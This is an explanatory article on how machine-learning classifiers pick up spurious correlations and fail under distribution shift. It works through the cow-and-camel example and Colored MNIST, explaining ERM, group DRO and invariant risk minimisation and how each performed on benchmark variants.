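# Colored MNIST and WILDS as tests of robustness to spurious correlations and distribution shift

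## What distribution shift and spurious correlations are, and how robustness is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph, "toxic" to an online comment or "tumour" to a tissue slide. In machine learning, a training algorithm fits the classifier to a set of labelled examples, and researchers then measure its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on examples outside that set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which people test or use it. A spurious correlation is, roughly, a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but that nobody expects or wants to hold in use. The two often occur together. The model learns the link, the data change so that the link no longer holds, and accuracy falls. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built datasets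 to provoke and measure this failure. Well-known examples include Colored MNIST (handwritten digits in artificial colours), Waterbirds (photographs of birds on substituted backgrounds) and WILDS, a suite of ten datasets from hospitals, satellites, online forums and other sources.

### Training data, domains and groups

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $P$ the probability distribution that produces such pairs. The training distribution produces the training examples, and the test distribution produces the examples used to score the model. Much of the theory assumes that the two distributions are the same and that each example is drawn independently, a condition known as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Researchers often create this condition themselves by shuffling their data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example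 of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits came from different people writing under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling discarded all information about how the data change from one writer to the next.

The usual training method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, ERM picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

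$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Every example has the same weight, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data supplies 1% of the terms in the sum.

A domain, or environment, is a set of data from one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one region or one camera. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat both training and test data as mixtures of domains. If $P_d$ is the distribution within domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share, then

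$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

In domain generalisation, the test domains do not occur in training. For example, a model may learn from the tissue slides of a few hospitals and be tested on slides from a new one. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion, and the usual aim is a low error in the domain where the model does worst. A problem can combine both. In one WILDS dataset of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images, and Koh and colleagues also want good results for every region of the world.

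When researchers suspect a particular misleading cue, they divide the data more finely. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms one group for each combination of a label and an attribute. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the paper uses hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender (male or female) as the attribute. The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Annotations that record an example's group or domain are called group labels.

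### The scores

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model $f$ labels correctly. On a test set of $n$ examples, with $n_g$ of them in group $g$,

$$\text{average accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g(f)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $\text{Acc}_g(f)$ is the accuracy within group $g$. The right-hand form makes plain that large groups dominate the average. Worst-group accuracy ignores the sizes and keeps only the lowest value:

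$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is average accuracy on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same average on data from a shifted distribution. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured both in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% on other photographs from those locations and 41.04% on photographs from nine new locations in the same region, so ID accuracy was about 81% and OOD accuracy about 59%. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. Scenery doesn't explain all of it either. When Beery and colleagues cropped each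 photograph to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. They also used scores on separate validation data to choose two versions of each model, one for familiar locations and one for new ones. Choosing training settings and a stopping point by such scores is called model selection.

Worst-group accuracy also measures robustness to shifts in group proportions. Sagawa and colleagues consider all test distributions that mix the groups in any proportions. Accuracy on such a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is never lower than worst-group accuracy, and it equals worst-group accuracy when the test set contains only the worst group. This guarantee holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via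 Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one training method's worst-group performance dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

### Cows, camels and why ERM prefers the background

Beery and colleagues ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. It tagged a cow on an Alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows at the seaside its top five tags included "beach" and "water" and not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues turned this observation into a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts, so a network can do well in training by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Such a network then fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

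Suppose a hypothetical training set of 1,000 photographs has 475 of cows on grass, 25 of cows on sand, 475 of camels on sand and 25 of camels on grass. One rule identifies the animal using only the background. Another uses only the animal's appearance and is right 80% of the time in every group.

| Group | Photographs | Background rule: correct | Animal rule: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 (100%) | 380 (80%) |
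| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 (0%) | 20 (80%) |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 (100%) | 380 (80%) |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 (0%) | 20 (80%) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 95% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 80% |

With a loss of 1 per mistake, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and the animal rule 0.20. ERM selects the background rule because it considers only average loss.

Giving the model both cues does not help. Suppose the animal's appearance suggests a camel but the background is grass. The appearance cue wrongly suggests a camel for 20% of the 475 cows on grass, or 95 photographs, and correctly suggests one for 80% of the 25 camels on grass, or 20 photographs. So 95 of these 115 photographs show cows, and the most accurate decision is still "cow". The best combination of the two cues follows the background whenever they disagree, so it misclassifies every cow on sand and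 every camel on grass.

ERM would choose the animal rule instead if that rule became more than 95% accurate, or if more than 200 of the 1,000 photographs showed an animal on the unusual surface. Adding photographs in the same proportions would not change the ranking, which fits the remark in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that scaling does not easily remove the problem. A larger model can still help if it gets better at recognising the animal itself.

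An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the background rule would again score about 95% on new photographs from the same source. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue for this reason that i.i.d. test accuracy cannot distinguish the solution a designer intended from an unintended one, which they call a shortcut. A shifted test set can distinguish them. The background rule scores 50% if half the animals of each kind stand on each surface, and 5% if the training proportions are reversed, while the animal rule scores 80% in both cases.

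Unlike these simple rules, a large network can use the background for most photographs and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with ERM on CelebA until the networks fitted 99.9% of the training images even in the worst group. On test images, average accuracy was 94.8% but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, so fitting the rare training examples almost perfectly did not make the networks accurate on new ones.

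The same paper also tests group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss and needs group labels for the training data. In the cow and camel example, it would pick the animal rule, whose worst-group error is 20%, compared with 100% for the other rule. On CelebA, group DRO did not help at first. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% because a network that already fits every training image has almost no loss left in any group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from fitting every training image, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM. Average accuracy was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ERM.

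Arjovsky and colleagues try to avoid spurious correlations by using the differences between domains. For example, pastures might appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it is unreliable. Pooling the two sets for ERM hides this variation. They instead want an invariant predictor, one whose features relate to the label in the same way in every domain.

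Spurious correlation is one of four basic kinds of subpopulation shift that *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes. In the photographs, it is the link between animal and background. A training set with few camels has class imbalance, and one with few sand pictures of either animal has attribute imbalance. If snow never appears in training but does in the test, the model faces attribute generalisation. Real datasets usually have several of these at once.

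### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use the word "spurious" in at least three senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, meaning that two things vary together by chance or because a third thing drives both. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews whose writers mostly like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" are then correlated with positive reviews. The review stays positive if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy", so only "amazing" affects the label. Likewise, a photo of a cow still shows a cow after an editor replaces the grass with sand.

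In the second sense, a spurious correlation is one that is *not stable across domains*. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Eisenstein's model of restaurant reviews has a parameter $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 that sets the strength of the correlation between food and sentiment. Positive reviews of pizza and negative reviews of sushi each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the two opposite combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. A review that mentions pizza is then positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$. The cow and camel photographs have the same structure with $\alpha=0.9$. For reviews from another city, or photographs taken on a beach, $\alpha$ may be zero or negative.

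Eisenstein suggests that the first two senses often coincide because, when circumstances change, how often things occur together tends to change more readily than what causes what. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows that they do not always coincide, using the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so neither causes the other, but the link is stable and someone could use it to predict tides.

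In work on language, features that do affect the label are also often called spurious. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so "not" appears with the label "contradiction" more often than it should. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to grouping negation with irrelevant cues such as the name of a film's director. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a statement that the differential adds up to a large sum, and without the "not" the contradiction disappears. They distinguish the two kinds of feature by the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced, and the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the feature produces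 the label. A director's name scores low on both, while negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use negation without relying on it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's internal representation, performance dropped significantly.

The third sense is *not wanted by the designer*, and it does not always agree with the other two. Bell and Wang discuss filters for toxic comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with toxicity, and Bell and Wang regard this correlation as true and stable. But a filter that uses it will penalise harmless comments that mention those groups, which most designers do not want. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe a correlation that is unstable but wanted. The answer to "who is the president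 of the U.S.?" depends on the year, but they want a model to have a default answer when the question gives no date.

Statistics alone cannot decide which sense applies. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding such cues in text classifiers, defines a label and an attribute as a spurious pair whenever the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability. By that test, a camel's hump would count as a spurious cue for "camel" if someone put it on the list of attributes. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition needs knowledge of the subject matter. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common concern, raised in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that the correlation is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is harmful (80) and that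 a person would not use it (53). Some papers raised more than one concern.

A benchmark's designer decides which cue counts as spurious, and experts can disagree. Sagawa and colleagues included MultiNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, because negation is linked to contradiction in it. Yang and colleagues used it with the same smallest group of 1,521 examples, but classified its shift as attribute imbalance, with no spurious correlation. Even in the cow and camel case, the answer depends on the purpose. For someone who sorts pictures from one farm and one desert that never change, the background rule is better, with 95% accuracy against 80%.

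The designer's choice of groups also directly affects the score. A rule that identifies the animal by its background has a worst-group accuracy of 0% when the photographs are divided into four groups by animal and background, but 95% when the same photographs are divided only into cows and camels.

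## The original Colored MNIST experiment

Colored MNIST is a real dataset, unlike the cow and camel example, but its designers also chose how often the misleading cue, colour, appears with each label. Arjovsky and colleagues built it in 2019 from MNIST's handwritten digits to test their idea of using differences between environments to find such cues. Researchers still test new training methods on it, as in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) and *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026).

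### How the images get their labels and colours

MNIST images are greyscale and show the digits 0 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues turn each one into a coloured image with a label of 0 or 1:

1. They give the image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. They flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$, which the model has to predict.
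3. They flip $y$ with probability $p^e$ to get a colour number $z$. The value of $p^e$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. They colour the image red if $z=1$ and green if $z=0$.

In the environment with $p^e=0.1$, a handwritten 7 has preliminary label 1 and keeps it with probability 0.75. If it does, the image is red with probability 0.9. If the label flips to 0, the image still shows a 7 but is green with probability 0.9. Colour therefore gives information about the flip in step 2 that the digit's shape does not. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) classes this design as "anti-causal" because the colour is generated from the label.

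Colour matches the label when a red image has label 1 or a green image has label 0. This happens for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, so the three are called the 80%, 90% and 10% environments below. According to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000, all shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels with one channel per colour. The model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 390 units.

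### Why the most accurate training rule uses only colour

When the two training environments are pooled, colour matches the label for 85% of images, and the digit matches the label for 75%. The label and colour flips are independent, so multiplying the corresponding rates gives the share of images with each combination of matches and mismatches.

| Colour matches label | Digit matches label | Share of training images | Share of test images |
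|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| No | Yes | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| No | No | 3.75% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy using colour alone | | 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy using the digit alone | | 75% | 75% |

Colour and digit indicate different labels in the two middle rows, which make up 32.5% of the training images. Only colour is correct in 21.25% of the training images and only the digit in 11.25%, so the most accurate rule on the training data follows colour whenever the two conflict. As in the cows and camels example, the best rule that uses both cues is therefore the same as the rule that uses only the misleading cue, and its test accuracy is 10%.

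ERM relies on colour even without pooling, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in each training environment. When the two conflict, colour is right on 20% of all images and the digit on 15% in the 80% environment, compared with 22.5% and 7.5% in the 90% environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) trained ERM on each environment separately and got test accuracies of 10.86% and 10.05%. They also trained a model to minimise its loss in whichever training environment was worse, and it scored 15.24%. That method fails for a similar reason, because colour is right 80% of the time even in the environment where it is less reliable, while the digit is right only 75% of the time.

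### What ERM scored, and why it was not exactly 85% and 10%

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported the averages. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Two other groups repeated the experiment and got accuracies closer to those calculated from the dataset's design.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
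| Colour alone, by arithmetic | 85% | 10% |
| ERM, Ahuja and colleagues | 84.88% | 10.45% |
| ERM, Creager and colleagues | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues | 87.4% | 17.1% |

A rule based only on colour and digit class has an expected accuracy of at most 85% on new images from the training environments, and with 50,000 images chance would shift that figure by only about 0.2 points. A training accuracy of 87.4% therefore suggests that the network memorised some of the training images whose labels did not match their colour. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) reports a longer run that supports this, in which ERM's training accuracy came close to 100% while its test accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared.

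Memorising could also explain the extra test accuracy. Colour does not match the label in 15% of the training images, but in three quarters of these the digit does. A network that learns these exceptions is likely to learn something about shape. Test accuracy does rise with training accuracy across the three sets of runs.

The table of image shares gives a rough estimate of how much the network used shape. Suppose that when colour and digit conflict, the network follows the digit on a fraction $q$ of the images and colour on the rest. At test, the digit is right and colour wrong on 67.5% of all images, while colour is right and the digit wrong on 2.5%, so accuracy is $10+65q$ percent. A score of 17.1% gives $q\approx0.11$. The same network would score about 84% on new images from the training environments, so memorisation would account for a little over 3 points of the measured 87.4%.

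A variant with 20% label noise allows a better check, because *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) reports ERM's accuracy at three colour-flip rates: 88.4% at 0.1, 55.0% at 0.5 and 21.7% at 0.9. A network would score 88.3%, 55.0% and 21.7% if it followed the digit on one sixth of the images where digit and colour suggest different labels, and followed colour on the rest. So ERM seems to learn mostly colour and a little shape.

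### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in the same paper, and Colored MNIST was one of its two experiments. IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ the set of training environments. IRM solves

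$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

ERM minimises much the same sum without the constraint. The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible for this representation in every environment. This rules out a classifier that does well on average but is not the best in either environment. For common losses, the constraint means that images with the same features must have the same expected label in every environment.

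Log-odds show why colour breaks this constraint. The log-odds of an event with probability $a$ are $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, with the natural logarithm. Under cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, the best output for a given feature is the log-odds of label 1 given that feature. If the two labels are equally common, as they nearly are here, these log-odds are as follows.

| | 80% environment | 90% environment | 10% (test) environment |
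|---|---|---|---|
| Red image | $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ | $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$ | $\log(0.1/0.9)\approx-2.20$ |
| Digit 5–9 | $\log(0.75/0.25)\approx1.10$ | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If the representation keeps only colour, the best output for a red image is 1.39 in one training environment and 2.20 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If it keeps only the digit class, the best output has magnitude 1.10 in both training environments and at test. Keeping both cues also violates the constraint. The log-odds of independent cues add, so a red 3 has log-odds of about $1.39-1.10=0.29$ in the 80% environment and $2.20-1.10=1.10$ in the 90% environment. Both values are positive, so the most accurate guess is 1 in both environments, but the best output still differs between them.

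The constraint is hard to enforce directly because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a scalar multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change as $w$ moved away from 1. If the gradient is zero in every environment, slightly scaling the output up or down would not lower the loss in any of them. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to ordinary accuracy.

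A predictor that outputs $s$ for red and $-s$ for green has gradient $s(\sigma(s)-a_e)$ in environment $e$, where $\sigma(s)$ converts log-odds into a probability and $a_e$ is the share of images whose colour matches the label. Its average loss is lowest at $s=\log(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$, where $\sigma(s)=0.85$. The gradients are then about $+0.087$ in the 80% environment and $-0.087$ in the 90% environment, and their squares add up to about 0.015. Both gradients are zero for a predictor that outputs 1.10 for the digits 5–9 and $-1.10$ for the digits 0–4.

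The colour predictor still has the lower loss, about 0.85 summed over the two environments against 1.12 for the digit predictor. The digit predictor has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. A predictor that outputs 0 for every image would also have no penalty, but its loss is about 1.39, so the loss term rules it out.

Arjovsky (2019) proves in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that two environments are enough for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. In these problems, a hidden cause (here the digit) determines the label, up to random flips. The label then determines a hidden binary effect (the colour), up to flips whose rate varies by environment, and the input contains both the cause and the effect. For almost every pair of flip rates, any representation with an invariant predictor across the two environments must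 discard the effect. His more general theorem for linear models requires a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters.

The two-environment theorem requires the expected label to match exactly across environments. IRMv1 uses a weaker test that only checks whether rescaling the output would lower the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to one bit for the digit and one for colour, and gives examples of environments in this simplified task where a version of IRM limited to rescaling picks a worse predictor than ERM.

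### How well IRM did

IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, about 50 points above ERM's test accuracy. A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained an ERM model on greyscale images, so it could not use colour. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. Given the flipped labels, 73.0% corresponds to correctly classifying about 96% of the digits as 0–4 or 5–9.

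The greyscale model beat IRM by 6 points, about a quarter of the 25 points between guessing (50%) and a perfect colour-blind model (75%), although the paper describes it as only slightly better. IRM's accuracy also fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale model, which suggests that IRM still used colour a little. A plot in the paper, showing how often the label is 1 at each value of a model's output in each environment, is consistent with this. An invariant model would give the same curve in all three environments. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few images. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the small samples are the reason.

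Reruns of IRM agree less closely than reruns of ERM. Creager and colleagues got 71.1% accuracy in training and 65.5% at test, close to the original. Ahuja and colleagues got 59.27% in training and 62.75% at test. The test accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.59 points over ten runs, so a single run could easily score near 50% or above 70%.

IRM's results also depend on the timing of training. As in the original paper, Creager and colleagues trained the network for several hundred steps before switching on the penalty. In the longer runs of *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments*, IRM's test accuracy rose early in training and then fell. The paper's hypothesis is that the model came to rely more on colour.

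### What the test accuracy shows

A model that guessed at random would score 50% at test. The network scored 17.1%, far below chance, so it must have used a feature that points to the wrong label in the test environment. That feature is colour, because only the colour rate changes between environments.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A model with 60% test accuracy may ignore colour but read the digits badly, or it may read them well but still rely on colour for some images. Comparing its accuracy in the training and test environments helps, because a model that ignores colour should do about equally well in both. The greyscale model is a useful reference for this comparison because it cannot use colour.

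A model could score above 75% on the test images only if information about the test environment had influenced its training or the choice of its settings. Predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests is right on 90% of the test images, but a model could not learn that rule from the training environments alone.

Choosing settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments tends to select a model that uses colour, because the colour rule scores 85% on these images and the digit rule 75%. Choosing by test accuracy avoids this problem but uses data that are supposed to be unseen. Creager and colleagues mention this pitfall and avoid it by keeping the published IRM settings for Colored MNIST.

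### What is artificial about the design

Colored MNIST is deliberately designed so that colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the training data. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels while leaving the colour rates alone. When they flipped more than 20% of the labels, ERM learned colour. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape was the better cue and ERM did well at test. The change should occur at 15%, where the digit and the colour match the label equally often in the pooled training data. ERM's failure on the original dataset therefore depends on the choice to flip 25% of the labels.

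Label noise also makes this a different kind of problem from the cows and camels. People label photographs by looking at them, so a picture of a cow on sand has the label "cow" in every country. The relationship between image and label stays the same, and only the mix of images changes. In his thesis, Arjovsky calls such problems realizable. He argues that ERM would solve them given unlimited data, a large enough model and training environments that contained the same range of images. He suspects that large networks pick up on backgrounds mainly because they have more parameters than training examples, and training then favours simple solutions.

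In Colored MNIST, the relationship between image and label changes across environments. A red 3 has label 1 about 57% of the time in the 80% environment, 75% in the 90% environment and 4% at test. More data would only help ERM estimate the training probabilities more accurately, and Creager and colleagues note that ERM would rely on colour even with infinite data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ERM can fail when the link between a cue and the label changes, but weaker evidence about why a network trained on photographs fails on an unusual background, where more varied data may solve the problem.

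The shift is also extreme. Colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. If the test images had been coloured at random, a model that used only colour would have scored 50%, the same as guessing. Reversing the correlation makes reliance on colour easy to see, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a model would lose under a milder shift.

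The environments are also unusually convenient for IRM because they differ only in the colour rate, while the mixes of digits and labels stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that make the distribution of features for each label the same in every environment could therefore, in principle, solve the task equally well. Those methods would fail if the mix of digits changed.

The designers also knew which cue was misleading and could split the images into environments that expose it. Ordinary datasets may have no such split. Creager and colleagues discarded the environment labels and used an ERM model's predictions to divide the training images into two new sets. IRM trained on these sets scored 68.4% at test, compared with 65.5% with the original environments. The method worked because the ERM model had learned almost nothing but colour. When Creager and colleagues lowered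 the label noise until ERM learned shape instead, the method generalised poorly.

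## Variants of Colored MNIST and the methods that fail on them

Creager and colleagues lowered the label noise in Colored MNIST, and a method that had beaten ERM began to generalise poorly. Other researchers, mostly in 2020 and 2021, changed the benchmark by replacing the image with two bits, linking colour to the label through a different mechanism, changing the rule for choosing training settings, or using ten colours. Each change affected which method performed best, or by how much.

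### Two bits in place of an image

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* removes image recognition from the task by replacing each image with two bits, $x_1$ for the digit and $x_2$ for the colour. Both bits and the label $y$ take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and the two labels are equally common. The digit bit differs from $y$ with probability $\eta$, which is the same in every environment, and the colour bit differs from $y$ with probability $p^e$, which varies. The original Colored MNIST has $\eta=0.25$, with $p^e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. A model is then four numbers, one output for each combination of digit and colour, so one can calculate what each method would learn from unlimited data.

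The calculation uses half the squared error, $\frac12(f-y)^2$, as the loss. At the original rates, ERM follows colour and has a test loss of 0.985, while a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5. Ideal IRM, which enforces the full invariance constraint, outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit and has a loss of 0.375. A version of IRM that only requires that rescaling the output not reduce the loss finds the same predictor. The practical penalty IRMv1 is based on this idea.

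The result changes when the digit is more reliable. With $\eta=0.1$ and training environments at $p^e=0.2$ and $p^e=0.25$, the three methods learn different predictors. Each output below has the sign of the digit bit.

| | Output size, digit and colour agree | Output size, they disagree | Loss at $p^e=0.2$ | Loss at $p^e=0.25$ | Test loss at $p^e=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
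| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, rescaling check only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The rescaling version depends on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is higher. The published table gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the loss calculated from the published outputs is 0.30.

A short derivation, which Léon Bottou contributed, explains why. Write the predictor as $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let $a=1-2\eta$ and $b_e=1-2p^e$. Rescaling $f$ cannot lower the loss in environment $e$ if

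$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e=w_1a+w_2b_e$$

This has to hold for every value of $b_e$ in the training data, so the terms with $b_e$ must cancel, which requires $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One solution is $w_2=0$, a predictor that ignores colour. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)$, and the remaining terms then give

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}$$

This second kind of predictor uses colour and still passes the check in every environment. At test, it is overconfident on the 18% of inputs where digit and colour agree, because both are wrong on half of them, and underconfident on the other 82%, where the digit is right about 99% of the time. These errors balance, so no single rescaling improves the loss. Among the predictors that pass, the method picks the one with the lowest training loss, which here uses colour.

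The square root is real only if $a^2>\frac12$, so $\eta$ must be below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original dataset has $\eta=0.25$, so this failure cannot occur there. Under cross-entropy, the corresponding limit is about 0.077. Adding training environments doesn't help if all of them have $p^e$ below 0.28. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the failure worse, because it moves IRMv1 from ERM's solution towards the colour-dependent one.

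All three predictors in the table follow the digit on every input, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Accuracy, the usual Colored MNIST score, would show no difference between them. The failure is in the confidence of the predictions, which would matter to someone who uses the outputs as probabilities.

The failure is milder in real networks. Over 100 training runs with random settings on coloured images with these rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse. The predicted failure was clearer in a network that processes digit and colour in separate branches, especially when their roles were swapped.

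Sampling error can also make the rescaling version fail. With $\eta=0.25$ and three training environments at $p^e=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, it finds the digit predictor when the measured rates equal the true ones. If they differ by half a percentage point or less, as they would in a finite sample, the only predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly is the one that always outputs 0.

### Selection, a confounder, or an effect of the label

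In the original dataset, colour is an effect of the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* keeps this version and adds others in which colour and label are linked differently. All of them reuse the three original values of $p^e$.

In the selection version, each image gets a random colour. An image whose colour matches its label stays in the dataset with probability 0.9 in the first training environment, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 at test, and an image whose colour doesn't match stays with one minus that probability. No labels are flipped, so the digit always determines the label, and only the mix of images changes between environments, which is called covariate shift.

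In the confounder version, the random flip that changes 25% of the labels is a hidden variable that affects both the label and the colour. Colour records whether the flip happened, with an error rate of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. If the two digit classes are equally common, colour alone doesn't predict the label, but it helps predict whether the label was flipped. The most accurate rule on the training data predicts the label from the digit for one colour and reverses that prediction for the other. This rule is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, the same as the colour rule in the original dataset. A hybrid version uses the original mechanism for 80% of the images and the confounder mechanism for the rest.

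The table shows test accuracy, converted from the published error rates, for different numbers of training images. A perfect model that ignored colour would score 100% in the selection version and 75% in the others.

| Link between colour and label | Method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | ERM | 52.7% | 84.2% | 91.9% |
| | IRM | 57.2% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
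| Confounder | ERM | 34.8% | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| | IRM | 34.4% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Effect of the label | ERM | 22.0% | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| | IRM | 22.9% | 39.6% | 67.2% |
| Hybrid | ERM | 34.6% | 37.9% | 40.3% |
| | IRM | 33.0% | 48.5% | 67.2% |

In the selection version, neither method is consistently better, and ERM overcomes the misleading colours once it has enough data. This supports Arjovsky's suggestion that more data would solve the cow and camel problem, where the labels are also correct, as they are in this version. In the other versions, more data hardly helps ERM but greatly improves IRM. But IRM has no advantage in any of these versions with 1,000 images, and in the version with a confounder it does only slightly better than guessing even with 60,000.

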